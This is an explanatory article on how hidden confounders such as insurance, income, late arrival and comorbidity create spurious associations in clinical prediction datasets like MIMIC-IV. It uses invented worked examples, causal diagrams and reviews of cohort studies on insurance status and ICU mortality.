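# Hidden confounders in clinical prediction datasets: how insurance, income and comorbidity create spurious links between features and outcomes

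## Clinical prediction datasets and the factors they leave out

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have some outcome, such as death in hospital, from facts that staff collected earlier. Researchers commonly build these models from electronic health records, which hospitals keep for treatment and billing. The records hold thousands of measurements per patient but very little about the patient's life before arrival. A patient's income, existing illnesses and how early they could see a doctor can affect both the measurements and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, and it is hidden if the data lack it or record it only coarsely, or if the model omits it. Hidden confounders can produce spurious links between features and outcomes. A spurious link is an association that exists in the data but arises from a third factor, from how patients were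 selected or from how staff recorded the data, so changing the feature would not change the outcome.

An invented patient illustrates what these datasets leave out. A 58-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure loses his job and, with it, his health insurance. For two years he skips check-ups and rations his tablets. His legs swell for six weeks before he goes to an emergency department, where a blood test shows very high creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Staff move him to the intensive care unit (ICU) and start dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. A hospital worker helps him apply for Medicaid, the US public insurance mainly for people with low incomes. He dies on the sixth day.

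| What happened | What an ICU database would typically hold |
|---|---|
| He lost his job and most of his income | Nothing |
| He had no insurance for two years | One payer category for this admission, possibly "Medicaid" |
| He skipped check-ups and tablets | No entries, as for a healthy man who needed neither |
| He waited six weeks with swollen legs | The minute he registered at the emergency department; perhaps a phrase in a doctor's note |
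| His kidneys were failing on arrival | Creatinine, potassium and urine output, each with a time |
| He had dialysis | Start and end times |
| Coders billed for the stay | Diagnosis codes for kidney failure and diabetes |
| He died | Date and time of death |

A model can learn from these entries that high creatinine is associated with death, but they contain almost no information about how much of the risk built up during two years without care.

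### What MIMIC-IV holds and lacks

The table follows the layout of MIMIC-IV, a public database described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). The data come from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which produces the database with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Version 3.1, released on the data-sharing site PhysioNet (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Researchers have trained thousands of models on the MIMIC databases, so this hospital's choices about what to record affect research well beyond Boston.

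The database takes heart rate, blood pressure, infusions, urine output and ventilator use from the bedside computer system, all with times. The hospital-wide system adds laboratory results, bacterial cultures, drug orders and, from the mid-2010s, a barcode scan for each dose given. For billing, trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per hospitalization from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and these codes contain errors. For outcomes, the database has deaths in hospital, deaths up to one year after the last discharge (partly from Massachusetts state records), and the admission and discharge times that give length of stay.

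MIMIC-IV records little about patients' social circumstances. MIT's guide to the admissions table lists insurance, language, marital status and race. None of the tables that Johnson and colleagues describe has a field for income, education, the delay between first symptoms and arrival, or frailty, the loss of bodily reserve that leaves some patients, especially older ones, less able to survive an illness. Some of this would normally appear in the "Social History" section of a discharge summary, but the MIMIC-IV team removed that section from every note to protect privacy, describing its typical contents as "social and logistical information which was irrelevant for medical care". Such information may be irrelevant to a doctor choosing an antibiotic, but it is much more relevant to a researcher studying why one patient arrived sicker than another.

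The dataset includes some information about earlier care. The admissions table shows whether a patient came from another hospital or a nursing facility. A separate table holds blood pressure, weight and an estimate of kidney function from clinics affiliated with the hospital, so many patients have a baseline from before they fell ill. The invented patient would have no baseline, because he had stopped going to clinics. A well-insured patient whose regular doctor worked for a different hospital group would also have no baseline, and the missing values would look the same for both.

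Hospitals collect little data on patients' social circumstances. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) cite the lack of standard, validated questions, privacy concerns, and patients' mistrust of medical institutions with a history of abusing minorities. Billing codes for social circumstances exist, but clinicians seldom use them. To fill the gap in MIMIC-IV, Yang and colleagues linked patients to more than 1,600 variables from three public databases, using only county-level figures so that nobody could identify a patient. These figures don't capture differences between patients in the same county, so an unemployed man and a surgeon who both live there are assigned the same poverty rate.

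Researchers can collect better data, but doing so takes staff time. For a French multicentre study, *Association of socioeconomic deprivation with outcomes in critically ill adult patients*, researchers gave ICU patients or their relatives a questionnaire about housing, income, health insurance and education, with translators where needed. Of these factors, routine US records mostly include only insurance.

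### Insurance as a proxy for income

A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for one that was not recorded. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) used insurance type as a proxy for socioeconomic position when they examined a model built on an earlier version of MIMIC. The choice is reasonable given what the database offers, but insurance type is a weak proxy, and how weak it is varies with age.

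Americans under 65 mostly have private insurance, often through an employer. Medicaid covers many people with low incomes, though the income limits differ by state. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Cohen and Briones, 2026) reports that 11.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured in a 2025 national survey. The share was 18.8% among those below the federal poverty level, 21.3% among those between one and two times that level, and 4.4% among those above four times that level. Uninsured adults are therefore more likely to have low incomes. But about four in five adults below the poverty level had some insurance, so a recorded insurer does not rule out poverty.

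From age 65, insurance status indicates almost nothing about income, because almost everyone has Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Cohen and Briones found that only 0.7% of people aged 65 and over were uninsured. Incomes within Medicare vary widely. A quarter of beneficiaries had less than $24,600 per person in 2024, while the top 5% had more than $169,700, according to *Key Facts About Health Care Affordability for People With Medicare* (2026) from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. About 12 million of the 70 million people with Medicare also have Medicaid, and recording this would identify many of the poorer ones. But MIMIC-IV has a single insurance column per admission, so an entry of "Medicare" can hide the second insurer.

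People can also qualify for Medicare before 65 if they have a disability, end-stage kidney disease or the nerve disease ALS, according to Cover Virginia's *Medicare* page. Medicare coverage is therefore a sign of serious long-term illness in a 58-year-old, but of little more than age in a 70-year-old. When insurance category is an input to a model, it combines information about age, illness and income in proportions that vary by patient.

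How a hospital groups its insurers also matters. Version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV had three insurance categories, and "Other" covered 47.2% of ICU stays, including both privately insured and uninsured patients. Version 3.0 split the field into Medicare, Medicaid, Private, Self-pay, No charge and Other. "Self-pay" usually means that no insurer was paying. Analysts still often merge the smaller categories. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used four groups: Medicare (52.8% of patients), private (28.2%), Medicaid (14.3%) and other (4.7%).

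The insurance field describes the payer for one admission, and hospitals have good reason to find a payer. Since 2014, as *Medicaid Enrollment After Hospital Presumptive Eligibility in the Emergency Department* explains, hospital staff have been able to give qualifying uninsured patients temporary Medicaid for up to 60 days and help them apply for the full programme. Medicaid can also pay bills from up to three months before an application. A patient who arrived uninsured could therefore have the same insurance entry as someone Medicaid had covered for a decade.

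The mix of people in each insurance category also changes from year to year. Fortune (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that recent changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade. If that happens, many patients listed as "Self-pay" in a future database would have been listed under Medicaid in an older one.

### Scores for earlier illness and present severity

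Comorbidities are illnesses that a patient has besides the one under treatment. Researchers usually combine them into an index. The Charlson index was developed in 1987 from one-year deaths among internal medicine patients at a single New York hospital. According to *An electronic application for rapidly calculating Charlson comorbidity score*, it covers 19 conditions, each weighted from 1 to 6 by how much it raised the risk of death. A condition that raised the risk between 1.5 and 2.5 times, for example, got a weight of 2. Under the weights listed in *Secondary prevention of acute coronary syndrome with antiplatelet agents in real life*, a French study of heart patients, diabetes counts 1 and moderate or severe kidney disease counts 2, so a patient with both scores 3. The same patient scores 4 if the coder enters diabetes "with end-organ damage", which counts 2.

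The Elixhauser measures are a checklist of comorbidities. Software from the US government's Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP) derives 38 yes-or-no items from the secondary diagnosis codes, which are all codes except the main reason for the stay (HCUP, *NRD Description of Data Elements*). For example, if a patient's main diagnosis is kidney failure and a secondary code records high blood pressure, the software marks a high blood pressure item as yes. For 18 of the items, the software also requires data on whether the condition was present on admission, because a condition that begins in the hospital, such as kidney failure, is a complication and not a comorbidity. HCUP also combines the items into single index scores. Both Charlson and Elixhauser count a disease only if a clinician found it and a coder entered it, so someone who has not seen a doctor for years may appear healthier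 in the data than they are.

Severity scores measure how ill the patient is now. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) runs from 0 to 71. According to *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a Scottish study of ICU risk models, up to 60 points come from 12 bodily measurements in the first 24 hours, up to 6 from age and up to 5 from very severe chronic illness. In the modified version that *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* uses, a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL or more adds four points and an age of 55 to 64 adds three, so the invented patient starts at seven. End-stage kidney disease would add five more if his file lists it.

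SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. In its 2025 revision, SOFA-2, a patient on dialysis gets the full 4 for the kidneys. As Ellen and colleagues note, the scoring rules treat a missing component as normal, so an untested liver gets the same 0 as a healthy one. A severity score also describes the patient's state in the ICU without recording how long they took to reach it, so of two patients with equal scores, one may have been ill for six hours and the other for six weeks.

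### How researchers measure performance and association

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. If the outcome is death, a model with an AUC of 0.80 ranks the patient who died above the survivor in 80% of such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ellen and colleagues follow a common convention in calling 0.70 to 0.80 acceptable and anything above 0.80 good.

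Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model predicts a 20% risk of death for each of 100 patients and about 20 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged but would make the risks from a well-calibrated model too low. Calibration therefore matters when a hospital acts on a threshold, such as calling a specialist when the predicted risk is above 15%.

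Cohort studies often report an odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 100 uninsured patients die and 10 of 100 insured patients do. The odds of death are 20 to 80 (0.25) for the uninsured and 10 to 90 (about 0.11) for the insured, so the odds ratio is 2.25. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that accounts for other recorded differences between the groups. If the uninsured patients also had higher severity scores, adjusting for severity might reduce the ratio to, say, 1.6. The model can adjust only for what the dataset records, so unrecorded differences in income and delayed care may still contribute to the 1.6. But if lack of insurance made patients arrive sicker, severity is a mediator, a step on the causal path from insurance to death, and adjusting for it removes part of the harm the study set out to measure.

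### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a treatment

Matos, Gallifant and colleagues, in *A Clinician's Guide to Understanding Bias in Critical Clinical Prediction Models*, list prognosis and support for treatment decisions as separate tasks for AI models in the ICU. The data for the two tasks can look identical, but each task requires estimating a different quantity.

A prognostic model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), where X is the patient's recorded features and Y = 1 if the patient dies. This is the share of patients with those features who die under current hospital care. The model doesn't need to account for causes, so if "Self-pay" is associated with higher mortality, the category can improve the forecast whatever the reason, at least while that reason persists. Such a forecast has legitimate uses, such as planning beds and preparing a family for bad news.

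A treatment decision requires comparing a patient's risk with and without the treatment. Let Y₁ be the outcome if the patient gets the treatment and Y₀ the outcome if not. The treatment changes the risk by P(Y₁ = 1 | X) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X), where X is the patient's recorded features. Each patient experiences only one of the two outcomes, so no database contains this difference directly, and a high AUC is not evidence that a model has estimated it. For example, doctors give dialysis to patients whose kidneys have failed, so dialysis may be associated with death in the records even if it saves lives. A prognostic model can correctly treat dialysis as a sign of higher risk, but a doctor who took that association as a reason to avoid dialysis would withhold it from patients who need it.

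Similarly, changing the invented patient's insurance entry from "Self-pay" to "Private" on the day he arrived might lower a model's estimate of his risk, but it would not improve his kidney function. Insurance two years earlier might have paid for the check-ups and the tablets, but the database has no entries from those two years, so it cannot be used to estimate the difference.

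## How an unrecorded factor links a measurement to an outcome

Suppose patients with high creatinine in an ICU database die more often than those with normal creatinine. Kidney failure may be killing some of them. Or people who come to hospital late may be more likely both to have high creatinine and to die. The pattern could also come from how staff choose patients for the ICU. A mortality model would learn the association in each case, but its origin determines whether lowering creatinine would save anyone and whether the association will hold in another hospital.

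### Diagrams of a confounder, a mediator and selection

Researchers sketch such explanations as causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. In the diagram for a confounder, two arrows start at the same factor:

high creatinine ← late arrival → death

During six weeks without treatment, a patient's kidneys can fail, which raises creatinine, and an infection or a weak heart can get worse. High creatinine and death are therefore both more common among patients who arrive late, so the two are associated even though creatinine does not cause death in this example. If the database recorded the delay, an analyst could compare late arrivals only with each other, and the association would disappear.

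Confounding can also make a useful drug look harmful. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model's estimate is 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers it to 11%. The likely reason is that the model omits past diagnoses of high blood pressure, a condition that leads doctors to prescribe the drug, raises the risk, and would remain if she stopped the medication.

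The diagram for a mediator is a chain:

low blood pressure → organ damage → death

This association is causal, so raising the blood pressure in time could prevent deaths. But a model that also includes organ damage hides part of the harm, just as adjusting for severity can hide part of the harm from lack of insurance. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues suspect that this happened in a study of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK. Its model included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and estimated a lower risk of death for smokers than for non-smokers. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

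The same factor can have different roles for different questions. Late arrival at hospital may confound the link between creatinine and death. It may also mediate the link between insurance and death, if uninsured people put off going to hospital.

Selection into the ICU has a third diagram:

high creatinine → ICU admission ← septic shock → death

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, 10% have high creatinine and 10% have septic shock, independently of each other. Whatever their creatinine, 40% of patients with shock die, as do 5% of those without it. Across the whole hospital, mortality is therefore 8.5% both for patients with high creatinine and for those with normal creatinine.

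Now suppose the ICU admits everyone who has either condition, and nobody else. It has 1,000 patients with high creatinine, of whom 100 also have shock, and 8.5% of the 1,000 die. It also has 900 patients with normal creatinine, all of whom have shock because they would not have been admitted otherwise, and 40% of them die. A model trained only on the ICU's patients would associate high creatinine with a much lower risk of death. Real ICUs admit patients for many reasons, so the distortion would usually be much weaker, but it could still hide a real danger or make it look protective.

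Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain the "obesity paradox" in the same way. In several datasets of heart patients, obese patients were less likely to die than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so a heart patient who isn't obese is more likely to have the disease from some other, more dangerous cause, perhaps a genetic one. If so, gaining weight would not reduce the danger from that other cause.

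### How large the spurious part of an association is

For a linear model, a short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let X be the measurement, Y the outcome and U the unrecorded factor, and suppose that

Y = α + βX + δU + ε

Here α is a constant, β is the effect of X on Y with U held fixed, and δ is the effect of U with X held fixed. Everything else that affects Y is in ε, which is uncorrelated with X. An analyst without U fits a straight line to Y and X alone. In a large sample the slope of that line is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X), where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and the variance measures how much X varies. Substituting the equation for Y gives

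Cov(X,Y) = β·Var(X) + δ·Cov(X,U)

The terms for α and ε drop out, because a constant has no covariance with anything and ε has none with X. Dividing by Var(X) gives the slope:

β + δ·Cov(X,U)/Var(X)

The second term is the distortion, which is zero if U has no effect on the outcome (δ = 0) or no correlation with the measurement (Cov(X,U) = 0). Sensitivity analyses use calculations like this to work out how strong U would have to be to change a result. If the second term is larger in magnitude than β and has the opposite sign, the estimated slope has the wrong sign. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) simulates such a reversal. Y rose with X within every site, but the average of U differed between sites, and a regression on X alone gave a negative slope.

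The formula is the same if U is a mediator. Let X be lack of insurance and U late arrival. The second term is the harm that lack of insurance does by delaying care, and an analyst who wants the total effect of insurance should keep it. No calculation on X, Y and U can show whether U causes X, which would make it a confounder, or X causes U, which would make it a mediator. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) shows the danger of ignoring this distinction, using the example of smoking in pregnancy. Among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. An automatic procedure would probably adjust for birthweight, because it predicts death so well, and could conclude that smoking protects these babies. A person who knows that smoking lowers birthweight would not adjust for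 birthweight.

The formula does not include the number of patients, so a larger dataset does not reduce the distortion and only makes analysts more confident in the wrong number. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) measured the consequences in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* by simulating studies of a treatment that had no effect on death but that doctors gave more often to sicker patients. In the milder version, patients with a 15% risk of death got the treatment 30% of the time, and patients with a 75% risk got it 60% of the time. Each simulated study adjusted for severity with an imperfect score.

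When the score had an AUC of 0.70, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm from this harmless treatment. With 10,000 patients, the rate of false findings rose to 100% as the score became less accurate. An AUC of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent the error, though in a second simulated population large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85. Sjoding and colleagues cite a comparison in general ICU patients in which APACHE II had an AUC of 0.81 and the Charlson index only 0.63. Researchers who adjust for Charlson alone may therefore leave much of the difference in severity unadjusted.

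### A worked example with creatinine and late arrival

In this invented example, creatinine has no effect on death. Hospital A has 2,000 ICU patients, and 30% arrive late. Creatinine is high in 60% of late arrivals and 20% of the others. The death rate is 20% for late arrivals and 5% for the others, whatever their creatinine. Hospital B is identical except that only 5% of its patients arrive late. Neither hospital records the delay.

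| | Hospital A (30% arrive late) | Hospital B (5% arrive late) |
|---|---|---|
| High creatinine, late arrival | 360 patients, 72 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| High creatinine, others | 280 patients, 14 deaths | 380 patients, 19 deaths |
| **Mortality with high creatinine** | **86 of 640 (13.4%)** | **31 of 440 (7.0%)** |
| Normal creatinine, late arrival | 240 patients, 48 deaths | 40 patients, 8 deaths |
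| Normal creatinine, others | 1,120 patients, 56 deaths | 1,520 patients, 76 deaths |
| **Mortality with normal creatinine** | **104 of 1,360 (7.6%)** | **84 of 1,560 (5.4%)** |

In Hospital A, mortality is 5.8 percentage points higher among patients with high creatinine, and the formula gives the same figure. Here β = 0, and δ = 0.15 because late arrival adds 15 percentage points to the risk of death. Of all patients, 32% have high creatinine, 30% arrive late and 18% are in both groups, so the covariance of creatinine and late arrival is 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.084. With creatinine coded as 1 for high and 0 for normal, its variance is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176. The distortion is therefore 0.15 × 0.084/0.2176, or about 0.058.

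A model trained in Hospital A would learn to predict a 13.4% risk of death for patients with high creatinine and 7.6% for those with normal creatinine. Suppose a drug lowered every patient's creatinine there to normal and did nothing else. With the new values, the model would predict 153 deaths instead of 190, but 190 patients would still die.

If Hospital B adopts the model, the predictions will be wrong even as forecasts. True mortality among B's patients with high creatinine is 7.0%, about half of the predicted 13.4%. The model would forecast 178 deaths among B's 2,000 patients, but 115 would occur. If B sent a specialist to every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, the specialist would see all 440 patients with high creatinine, although only 60 of them arrived late. The specialist would not see the other 40 late arrivals, because their creatinine is normal.

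### Why a test set from the same hospital cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and then test its predictions on the held-back part. This is a good test for overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of the training data that do not recur. But about 30% of the held-back patients in Hospital A also arrived late, so those with high creatinine die at about the 13.4% rate the model predicts, and calibration looks excellent. Collecting data on ten times as many patients from Hospital A would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

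Reddy and colleagues describe the general case, in which the joint pattern of measurement and outcome among patients with the same U is the same at every site, but the frequency of U varies. In the example, the mortality of late arrivals is 20% in both hospitals. An analyst who had recorded late arrival would see this and could correct the predictions for Hospital B, but an analyst without that record could not see which part of the data is stable.

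The shift can show up in the data hospitals do record. High creatinine occurs in 32% of patients in Hospital A and 22% in Hospital B. Someone who knew that it occurs in 60% of late arrivals and 20% of others could calculate each hospital's share of late arrivals, but nobody collected those rates. Hospital B's lower rate could also be due to a younger population. In their simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that giving a regression summary statistics of X from each site, such as its average, was enough to recover the right direction of the relationship. Adding a variable that carried information about U improved the predictions further.

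Splitting a single database by group instead of at random can expose some instability in a model's performance. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, set up such tests for 15 prediction tasks. To test predictions of hospital death among ICU patients, they split the patients by insurance type. A standard model was 6.3 percentage points less accurate on the insurance types it had not trained on, and the loss was 3.4 points for predictions of length of stay in the ICU. These losses show that what a model learns from patients with some types of insurance can fail for patients with others. They don't identify the cause, which could be income, earlier care or age.

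### Whether prediction needs causal reasoning

Some researchers think a forecast can use any association that is stable enough. Hernán and colleagues, who otherwise argue for causal methods, accept that a forecast needs no causal knowledge once researchers have chosen the inputs and the outcome and measured them in the right population. An algorithm can learn how the level of albumin, a blood protein, at ICU admission relates to death within a week without information about why they are related. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) wrote *Precision psychiatry* in reply to an article that had called non-causal prediction models possibly futile or harmful. They consider that claim "overstated and misleading", because these models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not the effect of changing a risk factor.

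The best evidence for this view comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They trained models on 16 prediction tasks, most of them from TableShift, using either all available features or only those they judged to be causes of the outcome. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on people like those in the training data and on new groups, where causal features should in theory be more reliable. The tasks included predicting length of ICU stay and death in hospital, for which an older MIMIC database supplied 7,491 features, only five of which were judged clearly causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only clearly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

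Confounding can harm forecasts when the relation between a feature and the outcome changes in a new setting. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in every group, so a model lost nothing by using them. Several supposedly causal features had unstable relations to the outcome, which suggests either that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that unrecorded confounders affected those relations. When Machlanski and colleagues simulated data in which the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome reversed in the new setting, the model with only the causal feature did better.

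Reddy and colleagues give hidden confounding a larger role. If the real causes are missing from the data, a model restricted to recorded causes is unreliable too, and extra features help because some of them carry information about what is missing. The creatinine example supports this. Creatinine has no effect on death, so a model restricted to recorded causes would drop it and have no inputs left. It would predict Hospital A's average mortality of 9.5% for everyone and forecast 190 deaths in Hospital B, which is further from the true 115 than the creatinine model's forecast of 178.

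Accuracy, the measure that Nastl and Hardt mainly used, can also miss this kind of failure. Both of the creatinine model's predicted risks are below 50%, so as a yes-or-no forecast it predicts survival for everyone. This is right for 90.5% of patients in Hospital A and about 94% in Hospital B. The model is therefore more accurate in Hospital B, even though its risk estimate for patients with high creatinine there is almost double their actual risk.

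The other camp argues for counterfactual prediction, which estimates what would happen under a stated treatment, whatever treatment patients in the data received, because treatment shapes the associations in hospital records. In *Counterfactual prediction is not only for causal inference*, Dickerman and Hernán (2020) imagine a model that predicts death from heart failure, trained where most patients can get a heart transplant. The most severely ill patients are the most likely to receive one, so the model would learn to associate severe disease with a lower risk of death. Its predictions would be badly wrong in a place with few transplants. Similarly, pneumonia patients with asthma looked low-risk because they had received intensive treatment.

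Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, followed 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis and estimated their risk of death with and without transplants. For a 50-year-old starting dialysis by machine, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 43% if transplants continued at the usual rate and 59–62% if nobody received one. The 43% is a sound forecast for a patient who may get a kidney under the existing system, but a patient who takes it as the risk of refusing a transplant would badly underestimate the danger. The higher estimate rests on more assumptions, including that a few recorded facts, such as age, weight and the Charlson score, captured how doctors chose patients for transplants. If doctors also avoided frail patients in ways that the data missed, the estimate would be inaccurate.

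*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) compares an ordinary model with a counterfactual model on simulated patients. Schulam and Saria trained both on data from hospitals with different treatment policies and tested how well each identified patients who would deteriorate without treatment. When the training policy changed, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.832, while the counterfactual model's stayed at 0.872. The counterfactual method assumes, among other things, that doctors don't choose treatments using unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome. When the counterfactual model was trained on data from another policy that broke its assumptions, its AUC fell to 0.829.

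Hidden confounders are also the main weakness of counterfactual prediction, the proposed remedy, and Dickerman and Hernán call it "riskier" than ordinary prediction for this reason. Researchers can check an ordinary forecast against held-back patients from the same population, but they can't verify the assumptions behind a counterfactual forecast this way, because nobody observes how treated patients would have fared untreated. Random assignment of treatment removes much of this difficulty, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees.

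Much of the dispute goes away once the purpose of the model is clear. Hospital A can use the creatinine model to estimate how many patients will die next month, as long as the share of late arrivals and the treatments stay about the same. Dickerman and Hernán would add that changes in treatment matter little if the treatment is weak or few patients get it. Requiring a causal model for this estimate would add assumptions without any benefit. But the advocates of counterfactual prediction are right that choosing a treatment requires more than a stable association. The association in Hospital A could hold for 50 years, and lowering creatinine would still save nobody.

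Moving a model to another hospital falls between these cases. The new hospital needs only a forecast, but someone has to judge which associations will still hold there, and that requires some idea of what produced them. Counterfactual methods can allow for a difference in treatment that the records describe, but unless a good proxy is available, they cannot correct for a difference in how late patients arrive that neither hospital recorded.

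### Why deleting the insurance column does not remove its influence

A hospital that worries about social bias might delete the insurance column before training, but the other columns would still carry part of the same information. Suppose that 500 of Hospital A's 2,000 patients are uninsured, made up of half of the 600 late arrivals and a seventh of the 1,400 others, and that insurance is linked to death only through late arrival. Then 14% of uninsured patients and 8% of insured patients die.

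A model that uses only creatinine still predicts a higher average risk for uninsured patients (10.2%) than for insured ones (9.3%), because 44% of the uninsured have high creatinine, compared with 28% of the insured. The omitted-variable formula applies here too, with insurance in the place of U. A linear model with both columns adds 5.1 percentage points of risk for high creatinine. Without the insurance column, it adds 5.8 points, because the creatinine coefficient then includes part of the association between insurance and the outcome.

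Real databases contain many more substitutes for the unrecorded factor. In MIMIC-IV, they include language, marital status, route of admission and the absence of earlier clinic measurements. A flexible model could combine dozens of these and bring its predictions closer to the real gap between 14% and 8%.

Deleting the insurance column ensures that two patients whose other entries are identical get the same prediction, but it can make predictions worse for the people it was supposed to protect. In the example, the creatinine model underestimates the risk of uninsured patients by almost 4 percentage points and overestimates the risk of insured patients by more than 1. If the hospital gives extra nursing to patients with high predicted risk, uninsured patients will get less of it than their true risk justifies. Recording the delay before arrival would help more than deleting any column, because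 once the model included the delay, neither creatinine nor insurance would improve the forecast in this example.

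## Cohort studies of insurance, income and hospital outcomes

In the invented Hospital A, uninsured patients died more often only because they arrived late. Researchers studying real hospitals have to work out the reason from the records. Most use cohort studies, which compare outcomes between groups of patients and adjust for other recorded differences.

### Deaths and treatment among uninsured patients in Pennsylvania

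Lyon, Benson and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Insurance Status on Mortality and Procedural Use*, compared 138,720 ICU patients aged 64 or younger in 167 Pennsylvania hospitals. Within 30 days, 4.6% of privately insured patients, 5.7% of uninsured patients and 6.4% of Medicaid patients died. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, they found an odds ratio for death of 1.25 for uninsured patients. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.04 to 1.50. The interval is wide for such a large study because only 5,814 patients were uninsured.

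*Insurance Status and ICU Outcomes* (Pierson, 2011) describes an adjustment for age and other demographics, the average income of the patient's ZIP code, diagnosis, comorbidities, ventilator use and severity on arrival. The adjustment hardly changed the result for uninsured patients, whose crude odds ratio for death was 1.26. For Medicaid patients the crude odds ratio was 1.42, and the excess disappeared after adjustment. Differences in the recorded variables can therefore account for the extra deaths in the Medicaid group, but not for those among the uninsured.

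Uninsured patients might also have gone to worse hospitals, and Pierson notes that small community hospitals admitted more of them. But when Lyon and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals, the odds ratio was 1.26. Pierson concludes that neglected health, late arrival and poor hospitals all fail to explain the deaths. This is reasonable for hospitals, because the analysis compared patients within the same ones, but too strong for neglected health and late arrival. Lyon and colleagues could adjust only for the comorbidities and severity that hospitals had recorded, and simulations by Sjoding and colleagues showed that an imperfect severity score can easily leave a false difference in a large study.

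Uninsured patients also got less treatment than similar insured patients. Their odds of getting dialysis were 41% lower, and their odds of getting a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, were 57% lower. They also got fewer central venous catheters, which are lines into a large vein. Hospitals may have withheld these procedures, but patients may also have refused them. In WHYY's *Uninsured more likely to die in ICU*, Lyon suggests that some uninsured patients may want less intensive care because of their beliefs or worries about the cost. Some patients may also have died before they could get a tracheostomy, which doctors usually perform only after many days on a ventilator. Decisions to stop life support can come sooner for the uninsured. Among patients with brain injuries, *Influence of health insurance on withdrawal of life sustaining treatment* reports a 29% higher rate of such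 decisions for uninsured patients than for privately insured ones, after adjustment.

Whatever the reason, the difference in treatment affects prediction models, because many of them use treatments as signs of severity. If two patients have equally damaged kidneys and only the insured one gets dialysis, the model can score the uninsured one as healthier.

Other US studies agree fairly well with the Pennsylvania result. *An Official American Thoracic Society Systematic Review* (Fowler, Noyahr and colleagues, 2010) pooled the earlier studies that had adjusted for other factors and found an odds ratio of 1.16 for death among uninsured ICU patients (interval 1.01 to 1.33). *Health Insurance and Interhospital Transfer for Critically Ill Patients With Respiratory Failure* (Harlan, Ghous and colleagues, 2025) examined 703,392 admissions of patients on ventilators. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.31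 for uninsured patients compared with commercially insured ones, and close to 1 for patients with Medicare or Medicaid. This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against hidden confounding because hospital records everywhere tend to lack the same facts about patients' lives.

### How age can hide a difference in mortality

The crude and adjusted results were almost the same in Pennsylvania, but they were far apart in *Insurance Status and Quality of Care in Infective Endocarditis* (Hozayen, Hozayen and colleagues, 2026), a study of an infection of the heart valves. The data came from a national sample of US hospital stays, weighted to represent 87,211 admissions. In hospital, 9.0% of uninsured patients and 9.4% of insured patients died, so insurance appeared to make no difference.

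But the uninsured patients were much younger, averaging 40 years old compared with 59 for the insured. Only 21% of them had recorded heart failure and 9% had chronic kidney disease, compared with 42% and 31% of insured patients. A group that young and apparently healthy should have had fewer deaths. After Hozayen and colleagues adjusted for age, comorbidity, injection drug use and other factors, the odds ratio for death was 1.25, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.43.

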